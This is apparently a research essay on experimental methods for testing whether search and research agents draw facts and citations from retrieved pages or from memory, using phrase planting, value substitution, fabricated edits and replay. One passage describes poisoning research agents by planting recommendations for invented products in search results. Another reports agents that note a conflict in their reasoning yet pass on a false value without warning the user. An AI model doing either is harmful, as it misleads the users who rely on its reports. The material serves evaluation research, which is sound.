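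The rate depended on which document contained the phrase. It was 57% for relevant documents the model had not previously cited, 55% for documents it had already cited for something else, and 12% (116 of 936) for random documents.

The phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the rate for random documents counts only those answers. If the 57% does too, Command R+ cited the altered document for the phrase in roughly 36% to 40% of all reruns. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may have added a citation without dropping the original.

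The probe also lacked a run to show how often the model would have cited the document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They define an attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage, words planted) − P(cites the passage, nothing planted)

Khan and Bhuyan's main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

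The table gives the results for Natural Questions, which Wallat and colleagues also used.

| Where the words went | Cited with words planted | Cited with nothing planted | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved but uncited passage | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 0% | 14.0 points |
| A passage from a different question | 10.8% (40 of 371) | 0% | 10.8 points |
| A passage cited for another sentence, counting any citation to it | 84.1% (58 of 69) | 100% | −15.9 points |

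The variant in the last row needs a control because it uses only passages that the first answer had already cited, and then counts any citation to them. With nothing planted, the model repeats its first answer and cites the passage every time. The raw rate of 79% to 90% across four datasets is therefore entirely due to how the experimenters chose the passages, and planting lowered it from 100%. When they counted only citations for the planted claim, the attributable rate was 10.6 to 19.7 points. The original study's 55% also counts only citations for the planted phrase, so it isn't inflated in this way.

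In the main variant, the control rate is zero by design, because the model gives the same answer to the same input and its first answer didn't cite that passage for the claim. With research agents, the experimenter would have to measure the control rate using sham runs, which leave the input unchanged.

The rate also depended on the material. It was at least 9.1% on each of the three sets based on Wikipedia but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses text from the web. The paper reports a pooled rate of 10.7%, but its own counts add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%.

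Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. None improved detectably on any dataset, and one, R-Search, was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because an agent loses no reward for citing the wrong passage.

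The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out small improvements. The agents also couldn't search. They received five fixed passages and had to answer in an unfamiliar format, which may be why one agent, Search-R1, declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model. The result is weak evidence of how these agents cite pages they find themselves.

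A model that moves its citation to the altered passage may also be citing reasonably. The instructions told it to use only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. In their own example, "Heath Ledger plays the" appears at the end of a text about the Joker, which comes close to stating the answer. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so some of the effect may be due to position.

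### Why planting and substitution rates are not comparable

Qwen2.5-7B had a planting rate of 14.0% on Natural Questions and a retention rate of 8.2% on ASQA under value substitution. The two rates measure different things. Planting leaves the fact unchanged and tests whether the citation moves with the words, while substitution changes the fact and tests whether the claim changes to match the page.

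A model can pass the substitution test and fail the planting test, or the reverse. Suppose a model reads 1981 on the history site, writes it down, and then picks a citation by looking for matching words. If the date on the page were changed to 1977, the model would write 1977, which would show that it used the page. But its citation could move to any page with the planted phrase. Another model might write 1981 from memory and always cite the first page about the bridge. It would pass the planting test because its citation wouldn't move, but it would still write 1981 after the date was changed, so substitution would show that it hadn't taken the date from the page.

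The two rates also have different denominators. A planting rate is a share of all cited claims, whatever their content, while a retention rate is a share of decided cases, which all involve a replaceable value. Abbas and colleagues add that Wallat and colleagues got their highest rates under conditions meant to provoke bad citations, so those rates don't estimate how often such citations occur in ordinary use. Planting is the better choice for testing whether matching words can attract a citation, which matters if, for instance, other websites might copy phrases from a good source.

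### Edits that should and should not change an answer

Rewording a page without changing its meaning, or adding an irrelevant sentence, should not change the answer. If the answer does change, the agent is reacting to something other than the facts. These edits are therefore a useful control for value substitution, which also alters the text. They can't show that an agent read the page, because an agent that ignored every page would also pass.

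Meng and colleagues combined both edits with four that should change the answer. They wrote 300 pairs of original and edited evidence for each of six types:

- **Paraphrase** changes the wording only.
- **Irrelevant insertion** adds text that has no bearing on the question.
- **Deletion** removes a fact that the answer needs. The agent must then find another route or say that the evidence is insufficient.
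- **Relation** edits change how things are connected, such as who founded an observatory.
- **Scope** edits change how much a statement covers, such as "none" to "not all".
- **Value** edits change a date, number or similar detail.

For the last three types, both the answer and its citation had to reflect the change. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5-7B that searched a small set of passages supplied with each question. The table compares a standard form of reinforcement learning with the paper's new method, which reruns the agent with some of its decisions changed to see which decisions mattered. Meng and colleagues trained eight copies of the agent with each method, so each percentage covers 2,400 results.

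| Edit | Correct response | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Irrelevant insertion | Same answer | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| Deletion | Another route, or no answer | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Relation | New answer | 58.8% | 69.4% |
| Scope | New answer | 50.6% | 62.3% |
| Value | New answer | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Both kinds of agent were much better at keeping an answer than at changing it. An agent that never changed its answers would do well in the first two rows and fail in the rest, so a study that only rewords pages could make agents look much better than they are. The failures in the first two rows may include questions that the agent got wrong before the edit, because a pass required a supported answer both before and after it.

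An agent may keep its original answer for reasons other than memory. One original passage says that Nila Voss founded Meridian Observatory, while the edited version says that she *funded* it and that Tomas Reed founded it. One agent still named Voss as the founder. The names appear to be invented, so the agent probably misread "funded" as "founded". Another agent kept naming the town of Bellhaven as someone's birthplace after the only passage mentioning it was deleted. If the town is also invented, it is unclear where the agent got the name.

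Agents had the most trouble with scope edits. When "None of the six sensors passed calibration" was changed to "Not all of the six sensors passed calibration", one agent still answered that none had passed, and another concluded that some had. Neither answer follows, because "not all" leaves open whether any passed. In research reports, the difference between "some studies" and "most studies" can decide the conclusion. Scope and relation edits can test how agents handle such claims, but a program can't score the answers by looking for a number.

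Even when an edit only changes a value, searching the agent's answer for the new value may not show whether the agent used the page. In another example, three clinics opened in 2018 and two in December 2019, and the question is how many had opened by the end of 2019. Moving the later openings to January 2020 changes the expected answer from five to three. An agent that used the edited page correctly would answer "three" and might never mention 2020. For a claim that combines several facts, the experimenter therefore has to work out the expected answer before running the test.

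### Choosing an intervention

| Question | Intervention | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the value come from the pages or from memory? | Replace it on every page | Follow rate and retention rate |
| Would the claim appear without this page? | Delete the page | Leave-one-out effect |
| Would the claim appear if no page contained it? | Delete every page that contains it | Drop in how often the claim appears |
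| How much did each of several overlapping pages contribute? | Delete different combinations of pages | Shapley values or ContextCite weights |
| Are the cited pages enough for the answer? | Delete everything else | How often the answer stays correct |
| Do matching words attract the citation? | Plant words from the claim in a page not cited for it | Citation rate with planting minus the rate without |
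| Does the answer depend on wording or irrelevant text? | Paraphrase the page or add an unrelated sentence | How often the supported answer stays the same |
| Does the answer follow the meaning of the page? | Change a relation or the scope of a statement | How often the answer and citation change correctly |

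## Writing edits that a careful reader could believe

An unbelievable false value can ruin a substitution test, as the larger date changes in Abbas and colleagues' experiment suggest. If every page gave 1902 for the opening of the Humber Bridge, an agent that read them well would realise that nobody in 1902 could have built a suspension bridge with a 1,410-metre span. It would keep 1981, and that answer would count as reliance on memory in the retention rate. The experimenter therefore has to choose edits that a careful reader would accept, which requires some idea of how such a reader decides what to believe.

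### How a careful reader weighs a page against memory

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a reader who remembers the original value and sees the edited one on a page, it can take this form:

odds after reading = prior odds × likelihood ratio

- prior odds = P(edited value is true) ÷ P(original value is true), both judged before reading the page
- likelihood ratio = P(page gives the edited value if that value is true) ÷ P(page gives the edited value if the original is true)

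If the result is above 1, the reader should accept the edited value. If it is below 1, the reader should keep the original.

Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the bridge opened in 1981, and gives 1977 a 4% chance and 1902 a 0.001% chance. Pages of this kind have the right year 95% of the time. If the bridge opened in 1981, there is a 0.5% chance that the page has 1977 by mistake, since the writer might have confused a planned date with the opening, but only a 0.005% chance that it has 1902.

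| | Page gives 1977 | Page gives 1902 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.04 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.04 | 0.00001 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.00001 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 ÷ 0.005 = 190 | 0.95 ÷ 0.00005 = 19,000 |
| Odds after reading | about 8 | about 0.2 |
| Decision | Accept 1977 | Keep 1981 |

The page is 100 times stronger evidence for 1902 than for 1977, because few writers would print 1902 by accident. But the reader already thought 1902 was 4,000 times less likely than 1977, so 1977 still seems more likely.

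A second page can reverse the decision. If its author found the date independently and also gives 1902, the reader multiplies the odds by 19,000 again, from 0.2 to 3,800. If the author copied the date from the first page, the second page would give 1902 whether or not that date is correct, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.2. With these numbers, a reader who isn't sure whether the second author copied should accept 1902 only if the chance of copying is below about 19%.

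This matters because value substitution changes every page. An agent that reads five edited pages seems to have five independent sources, so it has more reason to accept a strange value than a model that reads one. But a careful reader would also consider that someone might have altered all the pages. Suppose the reader puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that this person would choose 1902 at 1 in 100. Then, if the bridge opened in 1981, there is still at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that every page gives 1902. The likelihood ratio for 1902 over 1981 therefore can't exceed 100,000, and the odds can't rise much above 1, however many pages agree. An edit to 1977 avoids this problem because a single page is enough to make that date believable.

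### Why the reader needs a prior for the page

Which date the reader should believe also depends on how reliable the page is. If 1977 appeared on a forum with a likelihood ratio of only 10, the odds favoring 1977 would be about 0.4, and the reader should keep 1981. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) makes this point about conflicts in general, using Bayes' rule in logarithms with one term for the prior and one for the evidence. The prior depends on how often pages are right in the setting where the model works, which can't be learned from a single page.

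Some existing methods measure how much a page changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran tested one such measure on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it was higher when the supplied facts were wrong than when they were right. But when the facts were wrong, the measure was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). It can therefore show that the page and the model disagree, but not which of them to trust.

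Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps the question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, which come from the database Wikidata. An answer earns 1 point if it is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and earns nothing if the model declines. For a method that treats all conflicts alike, the average score is

score = π × (score when the page is right) + (1 − π) × (score when the page is wrong)

where π is the share of pages that are right. On a scale from −100 to 100, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong.

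An edited page is always wrong, so a substitution test covers only the second half of this formula. An agent can get a high retention rate by ignoring every page or by being good at spotting errors. The experimenter can tell these apart by adding cases where the page is right and the model's memory is wrong, because an agent that ignores pages will fail them.

### Graded edits in ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early study with both kinds of case. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Six models answered each question first without a document and then with one that contained the answer, either in its original form or edited to some degree. The researchers multiplied most numbers by a factor between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century. They used three altered versions of names, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob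 Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's value in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both switched to its value about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus rejected more false values without being noticeably less likely to accept true ones.

Models accepted fewer edits as the edited values got further from the truth. They also accepted fewer when they had given their own first answer a high probability. Both results fit Bayes' rule, since a strange value and a confident memory each lower the prior odds that the edit is correct. These models are long out of date and didn't search, but some of their answers show problems that can arise in any test of this kind.

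GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 20 mg, while the original document gave 30 mg. When the edited document gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When it gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again. A program that looks only for the original and edited values would call these last cases undecided, even though the answer came from memory.

Another question was about Whitney Jones's doubles partner at a 2007 tennis tournament. Without the document, GPT-4o answered "Tatiana Poutchek". With an edited document that named the partner as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it answered "Sandy Gumulya", the original name. It either worked out the name from the distorted version or found it elsewhere in the document. This answer would count as memory in a retention rate, even though the model's answer from memory was Poutchek. An edited name should therefore not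 be a distortion of the original.

A larger edit can be more believable than a smaller one. In the question about the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, the original answer is listed as 49.45 seconds. That would require a speed of over 700 kilometres per hour, so the minutes are presumably missing. GPT-4o rejected an edit to a tenth of this time but accepted an edit to ten times as much, about eight minutes, which is a larger change in seconds but far more believable than the original.

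### Three kinds of false value in web search

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, compared false values in a setting closer to a research agent's. Fourteen models answered 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection of factual questions whose maintainers keep the answers up to date. The models could search the web repeatedly with their own queries, but another model rewrote the search results to contain a false answer.

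Each question had three false answers. One was a plausible mistake, such as naming a former holder of an office. Another was the correct answer to an unrelated question. The third was an invented name or an implausible number, such as 54543 instead of the year 1971. The examples in the table are for a question about the chancellor of Germany.

| False value | Example | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
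|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible confusion | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Answer to another question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Invented or implausible | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent adopted the false value, out of all runs in which that value appeared in its search results. It differs from the follow rate in that its denominator includes answers that match neither value, and an answer can count as adoption even if it contains a warning. Answers that give both values without choosing between them don't count as adoption. A language model labeled the answers, and its labels matched the majority verdict of three human readers in 197 of 200 cases.

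For plausible confusions, the adoption rate ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. These rates may overstate how often models used the page, because many of the false values were once true. A model whose training data ended while Olaf Scholz was chancellor might name him without reading anything, and this would still count as adopting the page.

The override rate largely solves this problem because it includes only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without search. If a model named the right chancellor without search but names Scholz after reading the altered results, it almost certainly took the name from them. The mean override rate of 56.4% is therefore better evidence of the pages' influence than the adoption rate of 68.0%.

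Yang and colleagues also ran four stronger commercial models on 90 of the questions, using only plausible confusions. For these models, the override rate is based on a single attempt without search.

| Model | Questions on which it saw the false value | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
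| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models gave up a correct answer less often than most of the fourteen, though still in at least a third of cases. The differences between the four are too small to interpret: for Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The models also decided whether to search, and both rates leave out questions where they never saw the false value. If a model tends not to search when it is sure of an answer, the rates omit the cases where it relied most on memory.

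### Why invented names did better than unrelated answers

Agents adopted invented and implausible values about three times as often as real answers to other questions, though the invented and implausible values ought to be the least believable. The order was the same for questions the models could answer unaided, so the models' ignorance alone doesn't explain the difference.

This is probably partly because unrelated answers are often of the wrong type. No rewriting of a page can make it believable that the chancellor of Germany is the number 11. Even when the type fits, the unrelated answer may be a well-known person or place that the model can rule out. An invented name like "Teslan Fengrave" at least looks like a person's name. Yang and colleagues built such names from syllables according to real naming conventions and had a language model check that they were plausible in context.

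Bayes' rule suggests a second reason. Someone the model has never heard of may have become chancellor after its training ended. Any particular unknown name is extremely unlikely in advance, but it is just as unlikely that a mistaken page would invent that exact name, so the two cancel out. What remains is the chance that an unknown person holds the office, compared with the chance that a page makes somebody up. If these are 5% and 0.1%, and accurate pages are as common as in the bridge example, the odds are

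(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.95 ÷ 0.001) = 50

and a careful reader should accept the name. This doesn't work for a year such as 54543, which is impossible whatever has happened since training. The average of 36.9% therefore probably combines a higher rate for names with a lower one for numbers. Separate rates for the two would test this explanation.

The same study has a cleaner comparison for numbers, from another task in which agents computed sums, powers and logarithms with a code tool whose output the experimenters had altered. Agents adopted 35.5% of results that were off by a factor of up to 2 and 24.5% of those off by a larger factor, up to 101. The sign mattered much more than the size. Among the smaller errors, agents adopted 56.3% of results with the right sign and 14.7% with the wrong one. A wrong sign is easy to notice without doing the calculation, so an edit's size may matter less than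 whether a quick check would expose it.

### Real models are not careful readers

An agent may follow a page even when its reasoning includes doubts about the page. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that two Qwen models wrote before adopting a plausible but false search result. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 49.9% of the smaller model's runs and 59.3% of the larger model's, and it included the correct value in 17.6% and 28.5%, respectively. Only one of the 1,401 final answers contained a warning to the user. Across all fourteen models and both the search and code tasks, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result contained a warning, and most of those came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

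A follow rate can't show that an edit was believable. An experimenter who can read the model's reasoning can check a few trial runs for signs of suspicion and replace the edits that cause it.

Agents also responded weakly to information about the source. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to the search results and told six of the models to take them into account. Agents adopted 71.5% of false values with a score of 0.10 and 73.7% of those with a score of 0.95. An agent with no answer of its own might reasonably repeat even a doubtful page, but the scores would have influenced a careful reader far more. Labelling the results "Low" or "High" changed the mean adoption rate by only about 4 points.

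Bayes' rule thus helps show which edits are fair, but it doesn't predict what a given model will do. If a careful reader would accept the edited value and the agent still gives the original, reliance on memory is a more convincing explanation than good judgement. This doesn't settle whether following a false page is a fault.

### Choosing the fact and the false value

The easiest way to get a model to accept an edit is to change a fact it is unsure of, because the fact is obscure or changes often. For plausible confusions, Yang and colleagues found an adoption rate of 59.7% for facts that never change, 66.1% for those that change slowly and 76.6% for those that change fast. The override rate, which covers only facts the models knew, barely differed between the three groups (53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%), so the rise in adoption probably comes mostly from facts the models didn't know.

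Their experiment with delegated reading supports the same conclusion. Agents asked another model for summaries of papers and novels, and the experimenters replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, the altered summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described the model as based on convolution instead of attention. Agents repeated 24.0% of the false claims about papers published before the models' training ended and 55.4% of those about later papers. When asked about a detail in a long and mostly obscure text, they followed a false report 94.7% of the time.

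The drawback is that a test with only obscure facts shows little about what the agent does when the page and its memory disagree. Changeable facts have another drawback, because genuine pages from different years give different values. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the correct answers and the search engine to 21 April 2026 and giving the models the same date.

The false value should be of the same type as the original and close enough to be an honest mistake. The experimenter should replace a person with another person, and a year with one within a few years of it. For an office, a plausible rival who never held it is safer than a predecessor, because the predecessor's name may still be in the model's memory or on a page that the experimenter missed. But a close value may also be correct. If a bridge opened to traffic in one year and had its official ceremony in the next,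 the scorer can't tell whether an answer with the second year came from the edit.

### Changing the figures that depend on the value

Replacing one number can leave others on the page that contradict it. The Humber Bridge opened in 1981 and had the longest span in the world for 17 years, until a Japanese bridge overtook it in 1998. If an edit changes the opening year to 1977, it also has to change 17 to 21, or any reader could find the error by subtraction. The same edit must adjust any mention of the bridge's age, its anniversaries or what else happened in the year it opened.

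Such leftovers make the edited value less believable and can also reveal the original. The unedited titles revealed it in Abbas and colleagues' first run, because 1998 minus 17 is 1981.

Automatic checks often miss figures that depend on the original answer. Yang and colleagues' program made sure that the altered search results contained the false value and that the original answer and its known variants were gone from text, titles and addresses. That check would catch a leftover "1981" but miss a "17 years" calculated from it. A language model can look for dependent figures if it is given the whole set of pages, and a person can check a sample of its work.

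Keeping an edited page consistent means changing more than one fact, and each extra change gives the model another chance to detect a conflict with what it has learned. It may have learned that the record lasted 17 years even if it can't reliably give the opening date. Facts that few other details depend on are therefore better candidates for editing. For example, the number of seats in a small theatre is easier to change than its opening year.

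### Two copies with different invented values

In an ordinary substitution test, the original value usually agrees with the model's memory and the edited value doesn't, so the two runs differ in how believable the page is. The experimenter can avoid this by making two edited versions with different invented values and comparing the model's answers from each.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, used such pairs to check a method for storing documents in a model's weights. They took passages from reading tests, made two copies of each, and replaced the same fact with a different made-up name, number or date in each copy. The question stayed the same. Their control runs, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct simply read the passage, show how the pairs work in ordinary use:

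- With no passage, the model gave the invented value in 0.4% of cases.
- With the passage, it gave the value in its own copy in 93.8% of cases.
- It got both copies of a pair right in 88.6% of cases.
- It gave the value from the other copy in 0.2% of cases.

The first figure confirms that the model could hardly ever guess the values, so when it gives the value from its own copy, it must have read the passage. The last figure is a check on the experiment. If an agent often gave the other copy's value, text from one run may have leaked into another, perhaps through stored search results. The main drawback is that every question needs a second edited run.

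Pairs reduce the role of memory without removing it, because the model may still know the original value of a real fact. The experimenter has to invent the subject as well to remove the role of memory entirely. When Zhong and colleagues wrote passages about fictional people, organisations and places, the same model answered 91.4% of questions correctly with the passage and 1.3% without it.

But passages about invented subjects also remove the conflict between the text and the model's memory, which is usually what researchers want to study when they test parametric memory. In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues altered facts that the model had recalled correctly unaided, such as the location of a famous landmark. The model followed the passage in 84.7% of cases and gave the remembered answer in 11.9%. A test with only fictional subjects would have missed that 11.9%, because the model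 would have had nothing to remember. Invented subjects work well for testing whether an agent can carry a fact from a page into its report, but testing whether it prefers its memory to the page requires believable edits to real facts.

### Asking people, and asking the model without sources

People can help judge whether an edited page looks natural. The experimenter can mix edited and unedited pages, ask readers to mark anything that seems wrong without looking it up, and keep only the edits that readers mark about as often as the original values on unedited pages. Readers shouldn't know which value to check, since almost any number seems suspicious to someone who knows it may be false.

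Such ratings take time, and people's knowledge differs from what a language model has learned. Most readers would accept 1977 for the Humber Bridge, and many would accept 1967, while a large model may assign a probability near 1 to the correct year. Raters can therefore catch clumsy wording, contradictions and absurd values, but their ratings can't measure the model's prior odds.

The closed-book check gets closer to those odds, especially if the experimenter repeats it several times. There are four possible results:

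- The model gives the original value. The fact can then test whether the agent prefers its memory to the page.
- It gives no consistent answer. The agent will probably follow the page, and the result belongs in a separate group.
- It gives a third value, as GPT-4o did with the 20 mg dose. The scorer should then count that value as memory if it appears in the report.
- It gives the edited value. The experimenter should choose a different one, because its appearance in the report would prove nothing.

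The check of whether a model already knows the original value has to come before it reads the edited pages, or at least in a session that doesn't contain them. Pham and Tran took questions that models had answered correctly on their own and asked them again with wrong facts supplied. Although the instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right in only 8.2% of these cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 12.0%. A method that first had the models write down what they knew about the supplied facts raised these figures to 67.0% and 32.2%. So a model that fails to give the original value after reading a false page may still know it.

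Repeating the question helps separate knowledge from luck, but three attempts are too few when guessing is easy. A model that picks at random from four options will be right at least twice in three attempts on about 16% of questions. This affects Yang and colleagues' experiment on long texts, where each question had four options and the models averaged only 40.3% without the text. The override rate was 91.9%, but some of the "correct answers" that the false report replaced were probably guesses.

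How often the model answers correctly across repetitions also gives a rough measure of its confidence. An experimenter can make smaller changes to facts that the model gets right every time than to facts it gets right half the time. With an open model, the experimenter can use the probability of the answer instead, without repetition.

The closed-book check requires extra runs, and its reliability depends on the question. The results of Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a small change in wording can affect whether a model produces a remembered fact. A model may fail to give a date when asked directly but still write it while drafting a long report about the same bridge, so some facts that the check marks as unknown will be in the model's memory.

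## Delivering the edit to an agent that searches for itself

With fixed passages, the experimenter knows everything the model has read. A research agent chooses its own pages, so the experimenter has to replace the original value with the edited one everywhere the agent might see it. Suppose someone changes 1981 to 1977 in the text of the history site and in an encyclopedia's article on the Humber Bridge, but the agent's search results still show a line from the old version of the site that contains 1981. If the report then gives 1981, the scoring program will wrongly count the year as coming from memory, as happened with the unedited titles in Abbas and colleagues' first run.

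### How the original value gets back in

A search engine builds its results from its own stored copy of the web, so titles, addresses and snippets (the short extracts under each title) stay the same when the experimenter edits a page. Within the page, the original year can remain in a table, a caption or a list of categories. For example, Wikipedia has a category for bridges completed in 1981. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), which introduces a set of search questions based on Wikipedia, notes that categories expose many of the facts its questions ask about.

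Other pages are harder to predict. Mirror sites, web archives and translations hold copies of the article, and the year may also appear in a list of long bridges or a history of Hull. A model that remembers the original year may search for "Humber Bridge opening ceremony 1981", and the results will favour the pages that the experimenter missed, because those pages still give 1981.

The page may not state the value as a number. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how many publications an author has. The answer is 7, but the page that supports it could be a personal site that lists seven publications without stating the total. To change the answer to 9, the experimenter would have to add two invented publications to the list.

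A thorough edit takes these steps:

1. Write down every form of the original value, including words, date formats and any ages or time spans calculated from it.
2. Run the agent several times without an edit, and save its queries, results and pages.
3. Search the saved material for each form of the value. Ask a language model to find passages that imply the value without stating it.
4. Edit the text, title, snippet, address, tables, captions and file metadata together.
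5. Put the pages for the unedited runs through the same processing, so that the two sets differ only in the value.
6. Apply the edit to every later search and page the agent opens, and block other routes to the original, such as web archives.
7. Log the results the agent received, the pages it opened and the exact text that entered the model's prompt.
8. After each run, search the log for the original value. If a page or search result contained it, set the case aside as a leak. If it appears first in the agent's own query or notes, the model probably remembered it.

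### Logging what the agent read

An agent may see a page in its results without opening it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) treats seeing a page and opening it as separate stages. In one condition, the experimenters put the page with the answer at the top of the agent's first results, and the agent had to decide whether to open it. In another, they put a passage directly into the agent's instructions. The second method guarantees the agent receives the text, but it bypasses the agent's choice of sources.

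Agents can also read a fact without opening the page. The search tool in BrowseComp-Plus returns the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 86.5% of the questions, at least one document's preview contains the answer. A log of opened pages would not include facts read this way.

Conversely, some of the text an agent retrieves never reaches the model. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied three open-source research agents. One, Co-STORM, cuts the retrieved text to 1,000 words per turn. Another, OmniThink, passes on only the three chunks that best match each section of the report. The log therefore has to record the model's prompt as well as the pages.

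The log also matters for interpreting the rates. When Zhang and colleagues added a recommendation for an invented product or business to one search result per topic, Co-STORM received the altered result in 60.6% of runs. It mentioned the invented name in 30.7% of all runs, or about half of those in which it received the altered result. In a substitution test, an agent that never received the edited date, 1977, and still writes 1981 has probably used its memory. Such runs should be counted separately from those in which the agent received the edited page and rejected it.

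### A frozen collection of documents

The experimenter has the most control when the agent can search only a fixed set of documents. Chen and colleagues built such a set, BrowseComp-Plus, to make research agents easier to compare. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI's o3 model looked for pages that supported each answer, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them. After this, 830 questions remained, with a collection of 100,195 documents to search. On average, each question has 6.1 documents with evidence, 2.9 documents that contain the answer itself, and about 76 distractors on related subjects.

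These labels help an experimenter find the pages to edit, but they aren't a complete list. The distractors came from web searches on parts of each question, and the annotators mainly checked the evidence, so some distractors may also contain the answer.

The edit has to reach every stored form of the collection, including the prebuilt index that search tools usually work from. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents searched the BrowseComp-Plus documents with terminal commands and no index, so they could have found any unedited file left in the folder. Rebuilding the index after an edit can also change the order of the results, because a page edited from 1981 to 1977 no longer matches "1981" in a query. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the old index and changing only the text the agent receives, but then a search for 1981 will return pages that give 1977.

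If the edit is complete, an agent that still reports the original value must have remembered it or worked it out. But searching a small collection is less realistic. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* objects that 100,195 documents are few compared with what search agents normally face. *CORE* (2026) uses two larger collections, one of about 6 million Wikipedia articles and the other of 553 million web documents. A larger collection has more places where the original value could be missed, and it may not be necessary for comparing systems. When Chen and colleagues expanded theirs to 9.8 million documents, the more accurate of two search methods remained more accurate for both models they tested.

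The questions are less suitable than the documents. The question writers made them difficult for models as well as people, so a model will often not remember an answer that conflicts with the page. But *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* warns that BrowseComp questions and answers now appear in papers, logs and leaderboards, where a model could have learned them. A closed-book check is still necessary. An experimenter who wants full reports about familiar facts can keep the documents and write new questions.

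### Rewriting live search results

If the agent has to search the live web, a program placed between the agent and the search engine can change the results before the agent sees them. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple version that adds text to a chosen page's content whenever its address appears in the results, and leaves everything else unchanged. The web doesn't change, and the edit has no effect unless the agent's own search finds the page.

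Value substitution has to change every relevant result. When Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite search results, their program discarded any result that still contained the original answer. If none of the results mentioned the fact, the model added the false value to the most relevant one, so every altered set contained the false value, but some pages included it even though they had never discussed the fact. In the condition without false values, the model's target was the correct answer, which makes the two conditions easier to compare.

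The program stored its edits, so a repeated query returned the same text for every model and every run. A reworded query still went to the live search engine, and the editing model could edit the same page differently the second time. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) avoids live searches by answering each query with stored results from the most similar earlier query. This makes runs easier to repeat, but an agent that asks a very specific follow-up question may get the results for a broader one.

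If an agent can open pages, the edited value needs to appear on the page as well as in the search results. *Lazy Grounding* (2026), a study of misleading search results, gives each planted result a title, a URL, a snippet and a full page that repeats the snippet's answer. Without a matching page, an agent might read 1977 in the search results and 1981 on the page it opens.

### Replaying a run from one step

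Two complete runs can differ from the first search onward, even without an edit. Replay removes the differences that arise before the edit. The experimenter records a run, changes what the agent received at one step, then gives the model the history up to and including that change and lets it continue.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used replay to measure the effect of deleting documents. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times, and each search gave it up to ten passages. For every passage the agent had read, they deleted that passage, replayed the rest of the run and measured three changes:

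- how closely the final answer matched the correct one;
- how well the next query retrieved the passages that the question required;
- how many turns the agent took.

They rescaled the changes and added them into one score. They also gave the same kind of model only the question and one passage at a time, to see whether the passage improved the answer.

One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model that reads only this passage can't answer the question, but the agent put her name into its next query and found her party.

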